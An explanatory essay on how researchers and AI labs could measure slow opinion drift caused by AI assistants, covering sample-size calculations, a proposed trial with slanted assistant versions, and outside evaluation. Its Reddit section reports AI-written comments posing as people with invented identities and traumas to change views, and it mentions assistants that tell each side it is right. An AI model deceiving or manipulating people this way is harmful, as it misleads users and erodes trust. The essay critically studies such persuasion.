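Measuring an attitude with several ratings can cost less than recruiting more people. Suppose any two ratings of rent control by the same person correlate at 0.6, whether they come from the same survey or different ones. A study with one rating before the exposures and one after would need about 8,700 people per group to detect a shift of 0.034 SD. Averaging three ratings each time would reduce that to about 3,300, because averaging cancels out much of the random variation.

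### The *Dynamic Persuasion* experiments

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to measure accumulation directly by giving some people one partisan news article and others two. In November 2017, they began a three-wave survey about legalising marijuana, with at least a week between waves. In the first wave, each participant read an article supporting legalisation with MSNBC (a left-leaning news channel) branding, an article opposing it with Fox News branding, or an article about grocery shopping. They read another article in the second wave and none in the third. In each of the first two waves, a random half could choose their article. The researchers combined answers to many questions about marijuana policy into one score, which reduces random error.

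The persistence analysis covered people whose first article was assigned at random and who chose their second. The Fox article made people 0.133 SD more conservative than the grocery article did (95% interval −0.003 to 0.269). The effect was about the same in the second wave and 0.211 SD in the third (0.063 to 0.359). The MSNBC article had no detectable effect in any wave. The Fox effect lasted, but the increase in the third wave may be due to chance, since the intervals overlap heavily.

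Two follow-up experiments in July 2021 concerned breaking up large technology companies, one using articles and the other videos. Participants chose which of nine companies to break up and answered other questions about the industry. Those who watched the MSNBC video wanted to break up 0.485 more companies than the control group immediately afterwards, and 0.229 more a week later. Those who watched the Fox video initially wanted to break up 0.307 fewer than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant a week later. Across both experiments, only two of the eight effects measured after a week were significant, and both were effects of MSNBC on the number of companies participants wanted to break up.

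Many participants also dropped out. The marijuana experiment kept 61% of its 7,385 participants until the third wave, while the later experiments kept 38% and 54% for a week. Dropout was not systematically related to what people had read or watched, but at 61% retention, a study that needs 4,900 finishers per group has to recruit about 8,000 per group.

The test of accumulation used the 1,192 people who had no choice of article in either wave. They were split among nine combinations of two articles, with at most 148 people in each, so Baum and colleagues could conclude almost nothing about the effect of a second article. The 95% interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.97 to 5.65 times the initial effect of one, which is compatible with a large build-up, no build-up or a strong reversal.

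They then calculated how many people a better experiment would need to distinguish two doses from one with 80% power. Even if the second dose worked as well as the first, the experiment would need 12,146 people with three groups and 36,439 with all nine. If half of the first dose's effect had faded by the second wave, the gap between one dose and two would halve, and both sample sizes would quadruple.

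By the simple formula, detecting a difference of 0.133 SD takes about 890 people per group, or 2,700 in three groups. The published figures are higher, so Baum and colleagues seem to have allowed for considerably more uncertainty. The experiment would be expensive at either size, and they conclude that accumulation is "effectively unknowable" by experiment without strong modelling assumptions.

### Many doses are easier to study than two

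That conclusion is too pessimistic for drift. Baum and colleagues wanted to isolate what a second article adds to the first, which is probably the hardest comparison to make. It is much easier to compare many doses with none. Suppose each exposure shifts attitudes by 0.005 SD and 95% carries over each day. Telling two daily exposures from one would take about 700,000 people per group, without baseline answers. Sixty daily exposures produce a much larger shift:

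| Daily carry-over | Shift after 60 days | People per group | With baseline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.010 SD | 157,000 | 56,500 |
| 95% | 0.095 SD | 1,730 | 620 |
| 99% | 0.226 SD | 310 | 110 |

If effects fade within a day or two, most researchers still couldn't run the experiment, but little drift would build up anyway.

Comparing sixty exposures with none measures their total effect, but the first exposure might have caused all of it. A third group that receives a single exposure on the last day would show whether it did. At 95% carry-over, a study that collects no baseline answers needs about 1,900 people per group to distinguish sixty exposures from one, hardly more than it needs to distinguish sixty from none.

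Measuring how the effect builds up is harder. To show that the shift was still growing between day 30 and day 60, a study would need about 680 people per group at 99% carry-over but about 22,000 at 95%, even with baseline answers and a correlation of 0.8 between surveys. Repeated exposures may also lose their effect. Baum and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on repetition. In Levendusky's, repeated partisan editorials polarised people more than a single one did, though the second added less than the first. In Lecheler and de Vreese's, repetition may have added nothing. If later exposures have much less effect than early ones, the sample sizes in the table are too small.

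### When can a study conclude that drift is negligible?

To conclude that drift is negligible, and not just too small for their study to detect, researchers have to choose the smallest change that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. They need to choose it before seeing the data, or they could pick whatever threshold gives the answer they want.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the smallest effect of interest, in either direction. If that effect is 0.05 SD, researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether it lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 SD. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% error rate. Riesthuis and Woods reached this kind of conclusion about repeated opinions, using a threshold of 0.2 points.

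Whether Kalla's result rules out drift depends on the threshold. With a correlation of 0.7 between first and last answers, the 90% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.085 SD, which rules out a shift of 0.10 SD but not one of 0.05 SD.

One way to choose a threshold is to estimate how many people a shift would move from one side of an issue to the other. If attitudes follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a shift of 0.05 SD moves about 2 percentage points of the public across. That could decide a close referendum, but it would matter little on a trivial question, such as which font looks friendlier.

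When the true effect is zero, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing the test is

n per group ≈ 17.1/(smallest effect of interest)²

A threshold of 0.05 SD requires about 6,850 people per group, or 2,470 if baseline answers correlate at 0.8 with later ones. If the true effect were 0.02 SD, the study would need about twice as many people, because the estimate would tend to fall closer to the threshold.

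The threshold should also account for the study's length. After eight weeks of daily exposure at 99% carry-over, a shift has reached only 43% of its ceiling. To conclude that the ceiling is below 0.10 SD, researchers would therefore have to rule out an eight-week shift of 0.043 SD. With the same baseline answers, that takes about 3,300 people per group. At 99.9% carry-over, the shift reaches only about 5% of its ceiling in eight weeks, and the study would need about 208,000 people per group. Extending it to a year would reduce that to about 6,600, or somewhat more, since answers a year apart are likely to correlate less closely. If effects are that persistent, following people for longer costs far less than recruiting more of them.

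## How could an AI lab test its own models for slow drift?

A lab could give volunteers versions of its assistant that lean by different amounts, let them use it for at least twelve weeks, and keep surveying their views after they stop. Kalla's experiment comes closest, but it lasted eight weeks and tested one kind of hidden persuasion on one policy. The trial proposed below combines existing methods.

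### A proposed trial

Researchers randomly assign adult volunteers to four groups. The first gets no assistant and is paid to stay off other chatbots. The second gets the lab's assistant, adjusted to be as even-handed as possible on the trial's topic. The third gets a version with a slight slant, about as strong as an ordinary model's, and the fourth gets one with a stronger slant. The lab can set the strength of the slant with written instructions or with graded steering, as in the companionship trial.

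The topic should be minor, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, an example that *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives from experiments on AI persuasion. Suppose the office worker volunteers and gets the stronger slant. Every evening she spends a few minutes planning the next day with the assistant, which tends to suggest a run before work and mention the advantages of mornings. Everything it tells her is true, but it leaves things out. For a random half of each slanted group, the assistant favours evenings instead. This way the trial doesn't push the volunteers as a whole in either direction, and comparing the two halves gives researchers twice as large a difference to detect.

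The daily planning task makes the trial less natural, but without it people might rarely discuss exercise. Kalla's effect may have been small because the topic rarely came up. The assistant's logs show how often each person discussed exercise and what the assistant said.

Volunteers answer the same survey at the start, after four, eight and twelve weeks, and again four and twelve weeks after they stop. It covers:

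- attitudes (how favourably they rate morning exercise, from 0 to 100)
- beliefs (whether morning exercise improves sleep, for example)
- perceived norms (how many adults in 100 exercise in the morning, and how many think people should)
- acceptability (whether it is fine to let AI plan one's day)

The last question is mainly useful for comparing the unslanted assistant with no assistant, because views of AI moved more than other views in earlier trials. Researchers should also record a choice that volunteers make, such as whether they take a free pass for a morning or an evening class, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on attitudes were a poor predictor of effects on behaviour.

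The survey also includes a few topics that the assistant never discusses, such as whether libraries should charge late fees. If the morning and evening halves come to differ on library fees, the slant is unlikely to be the cause. Uneven dropout or careless answering is more plausible, and either could also have distorted the results on exercise.

Before the trial starts, the researchers publish the smallest effect that would matter. One point on the 0 to 100 scale is a reasonable choice, which is 0.04 SD if the SD is 25. With good baseline answers, about 2,000 people in each slanted group would have to finish the trial to detect an effect that small. If only 61% finish, as in the marijuana experiment by Baum and colleagues, the four groups together need about 13,000 volunteers.

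Surveying people after they stop helps to show what kind of effect the researchers have found. Suppose the stronger slant has shifted attitudes by 0.10 SD at week 12. Three different processes could have produced that result:

| Process | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | 4 weeks after stopping | 12 weeks after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds and fades quickly (95% daily carry-over) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
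| Builds and fades slowly (99%) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Forms in the first few days and stays | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each figure would have a margin of error of almost 0.03 SD, so the surveys during use might not distinguish the first process from the third, but the surveys after use would.

Twelve weeks is still short, because at 99% carry-over, a shift small enough to fall below 0.04 SD at week 12 could still grow to about 0.07 SD.

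### Tests inside the product

A lab with millions of users can also randomise what they get in the product itself. This avoids the artificial planning task, and the experiment can run for longer.

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group: random users keep an older version | The effect of whatever changed between the versions | The effect of anything the versions share, including a common slant |
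| Staggered release: random groups get a feature on different dates | The effect of having the feature for as long as others wait for it | Effects that appear after everyone has it |
| Random encouragement: random users see a prompt to try a feature | The effect on people who use the feature because of the prompt | The effect on people who would use it anyway, or never |
| Community assignment: whole towns or workplaces get a feature or don't | The total effect, including what people pick up from one another | Small effects, unless there are many communities; influence from outside |

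Staggered releases are the easiest to arrange because labs often release features gradually anyway. But these releases often go country by country, and then the lab has to assume that opinion in all the countries would have moved in parallel without the feature. Choosing the order of countries at random removes the need for that assumption.

Encouragement suits features that a lab can't fairly withhold. Suppose a random half of users see a prompt to try AI news summaries. Of these, 30% use the summaries, compared with 20% of the other half. If the two halves' attitudes differ by 0.005 SD, then

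effect of using the summaries = difference in attitudes ÷ difference in use = 0.005/0.10 = 0.05 SD

for the one user in ten who tried them because of the prompt. This works only if the prompt affects attitudes solely through use of the summaries. A prompt such as "See what's happening with rents in your city" might set people thinking about rents whether or not they tap on it. The design is also expensive, because detecting a difference of 0.005 SD takes more than 200,000 people in each half, all of whom have to answer a survey.

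Community assignment is the only one of the four that is built to catch changes in norms, since people learn what is normal from one another as well as from the assistant. Its cost comes from the similarity of neighbours. If a lab surveys 500 users in each town and the answers of two people in the same town correlate at only 0.01, it needs

1 + 499 × 0.01 ≈ 6

times as many people as it would with individual assignment. A useful variation is to switch the feature on for only half of the users in some towns. If the other half's estimates of local opinion also change, compared with towns that don't have the feature at all, the change has spread from person to person.

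These designs measure attitudes only if users answer surveys, which many will ignore. The lab should report response rates for each group, since uneven rates could distort the comparison.

### Could a lab do without people?

Auditing a model's slant is much cheaper than running a trial. The lab asks the model many questions, scores each answer from −1 to 1 according to which side it favours, and averages the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a million answers give the average to within about 0.001. But the audit doesn't measure how the answers affect people. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ordinary answers from models with a measurable slant had no detectable effect on opinion.

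The average slant across users can also be zero when every user gets slanted answers. If an assistant tells both supporters and opponents of rent control that they are right, the two slants cancel out in the average, but each person hears one side for months. A lab should therefore also calculate the slant each user receives, using real conversations with names removed. Measuring both would be a good way to choose which topics to test on people. If neither measurement shows a slant on a topic, a steady push in one direction is unlikely there.

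A more ambitious shortcut is to replace the people with language models that play long-term users. Models can be quite good at imitating people's opinions at a single moment. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated versions of real people reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But studying drift requires simulating how opinions change, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested simulations on static opinions.

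The evidence on how well simulations reproduce changes in people's views is discouraging. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated people with matched real participants. For some but not all of the models tested, the simulated people ended up with significantly different views from the real ones. The simulations were statistically indistinguishable from people only when the researchers supplied realistic starting views, and they got steadily worse as the starting views moved away from real ones. A lab simulating a year of use would have real starting views only for the first day, and each later day's starting views would come from the simulation.

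Small errors would also build up. If real users' daily carry-over were 95% and simulated users' were 97%, the simulated ceiling would be two thirds too high. A lab that compared a single conversation with real data would hardly notice the difference.

Simulated people also vary too little. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), their answers about distrust of the health care system clustered more tightly than real people's answers, with few at the extremes. This would distort any effect a lab reported in standard deviations (SDs). A one-point shift is 0.04 SD when the SD is 25, but 0.07 SD when it is 15.

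Simulated users are more useful for testing the assistant than for standing in for people. They can hold thousands of long conversations with the assistant, and the lab can check whether its slant grows by the hundredth message. They might eventually stand in for people too, but a lab would first have to run a trial like the one above and see whether simulated volunteers reproduced its results, including how the effect fades after people stop using the assistant.

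### The Reddit experiment

A covert test would avoid some of the problems with volunteers, because people who don't know about a study can't guess its purpose. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025, posting AI-written arguments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their own summary, describes three versions. In one, a second model inferred each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from past posts to tailor the reply. Its comments earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, 18% of the time, compared with 17% for a version without this information and 3% for human comments.

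People on the forum objected to the experiment even though the university's ethics committee had approved it, a researcher checked every comment before it was posted, and the team planned to tell the forum afterwards. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. Some comments claimed professional authority or a personal trauma. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the paper on the experiment was withdrawn from circulation. Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment discontinued, although by their timeline the posting had finished before the researchers contacted the moderators.

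The evidence was also weaker than the headline rates suggest. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, but not to AI or human replies, so the comparison with people wasn't randomised. They left out more than half of the 1,061 posts because users had deleted them. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of about 8%. A delta records what someone is willing to concede in public that day, so it wouldn't help measure drift.

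A lab's trial could avoid the worst of this by telling volunteers that they are using an AI and taking part in research, and by not giving the assistant an invented past. Deciding how much to tell them about the assistant's slant would be difficult.

### What should volunteers know?

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no notice and by 13.1 when they saw a label identifying it as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim. People who saw this notice also argued back more and found the conversation more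 manipulative.

The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. A lab can therefore tell volunteers this without weakening the experiment. But if volunteers also know that their assistant favours mornings, the trial measures the slant's effect on people who are watching for it, which ordinary users aren't. If the effect halved, as it did there, the trial would also need four times as many people to detect it.

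As a compromise, the lab could ask for consent in general terms, telling volunteers that some versions of the assistant may favour one side of everyday questions and that they will find out at the end which version they had. This would probably weaken the effect less than the notice in the experiment did, because it names no topic and people would read it weeks before most of the conversations. That is a guess, but the lab could check it by giving the full details to a few hundred randomly chosen volunteers and comparing them with the rest.

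A lab can also test for drift by reducing exposure instead of adding it. If an audit finds that the lab's current assistant leans, the lab can remove the lean for a random group of volunteers and leave everyone else with the product they already use, so nobody receives more slant than before. However, the lean may already have changed people's views, and removing it may not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on changed people's views, but switching it off had little effect. A lab that found no effect from removing a lean would have to test new users before concluding that the lean was harmless.

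Low-stakes topics limit the harm if the slant changes people's views. Besides exercise times, a lab could use choices like the one in the experiments by Salvi and colleagues, where the worst outcome was a less suitable free e-book. Views on such topics are probably easier to shift than political views, so a clear effect on them wouldn't imply an effect on views about immigration. A null result would be more informative, because if twelve weeks of daily slant didn't change what people think about morning exercise, an occasional remark would be unlikely to change their vote.

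Researchers can also correct the slant afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories with some participants, whose belief in them rose. Later corrections reversed the increase. This is encouraging, but the corrections addressed claims that can be refuted. If the office worker has come to enjoy morning runs, learning that her assistant favoured them may change nothing, and it isn't obvious that it should.

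Debriefing also conflicts with the follow-up surveys, since researchers can't measure how long an effect lasts once they have tried to undo it. They could debrief a random half of the volunteers at week 12 and the rest after the final survey, then compare the halves to see whether debriefing works. The delay does little harm on a topic like exercise, and a lab shouldn't add slant on topics where the delay would do harm.

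### Who should run the trial and publish it?

Only the lab can build the model versions and supply logs of each volunteer's exposure, but it has an interest in finding no drift. Outside researchers should therefore hold the list of who got which version, run the surveys and publish the analysis. The Zurich case suggests that approval from an ethics committee isn't enough, so it would be sensible to have some ordinary users review the plan as well.

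Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI described their first task as examining alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That task doesn't cover slow changes in what users think.

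The terms would also need to change. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment. The proposed trial would last twice as long, even before any follow-up. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That rule might cover a version that a lab had deliberately slanted for a trial, and the public would then see results only for the unslanted version. An agreement for a drift trial would have to exempt slanted versions from the rule.

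Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It also reports that experts worry because the companies choose their own reviewers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, calls the assessors' access very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

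Redaction may be less of a problem for drift than for other subjects. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. Competitors would learn nothing about how to train a model from an average shift of 0.03 SD in views about exercise. A lab might still want to withhold an embarrassing result, so the researchers should register their plan publicly and agree a publication date before anyone knows the result.

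### Does a one-point shift count as harm?

Kalla's effect of 0.034 SD was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Among 200 million users, a shift that size would change 2 million answers.

This could be called harm partly because the changes would all go the same way. If 1% of voters switch from one side to the other, the gap between the sides changes by 2 points, which is enough to decide a close referendum. A single company would have caused this, perhaps without meaning to, and no individual user could detect it or complain. A popular assistant's lean may also meet little opposition.

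However, people accept many influences of about this size. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign ads moved ratings of candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and few people think ads should be banned for that. Any useful answer will shift some opinions, often because it contains facts the reader didn't know, so a rule against every one-point shift would forbid informing people. A shift in opinion may also never change behaviour. Tadepalli found hardly any sign of AI persuasion in elections, despite its large effects in studies.

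The comparison with ads is less reassuring than it looks, because viewers know that advertisers want something from them. The cause of a shift seems to matter more than whether it is one point or two. If an assistant's users drift because it reports the evidence accurately, the lab has nothing to fix, but if they drift because it habitually mentions one side's reasons first, the lab should correct that even when the effect is a single point, since the correction takes little effort and no user asked for the slant. Delaying or withdrawing a model is much more disruptive, and would require evidence of a larger shift, or of one that affects something like whether people vote.
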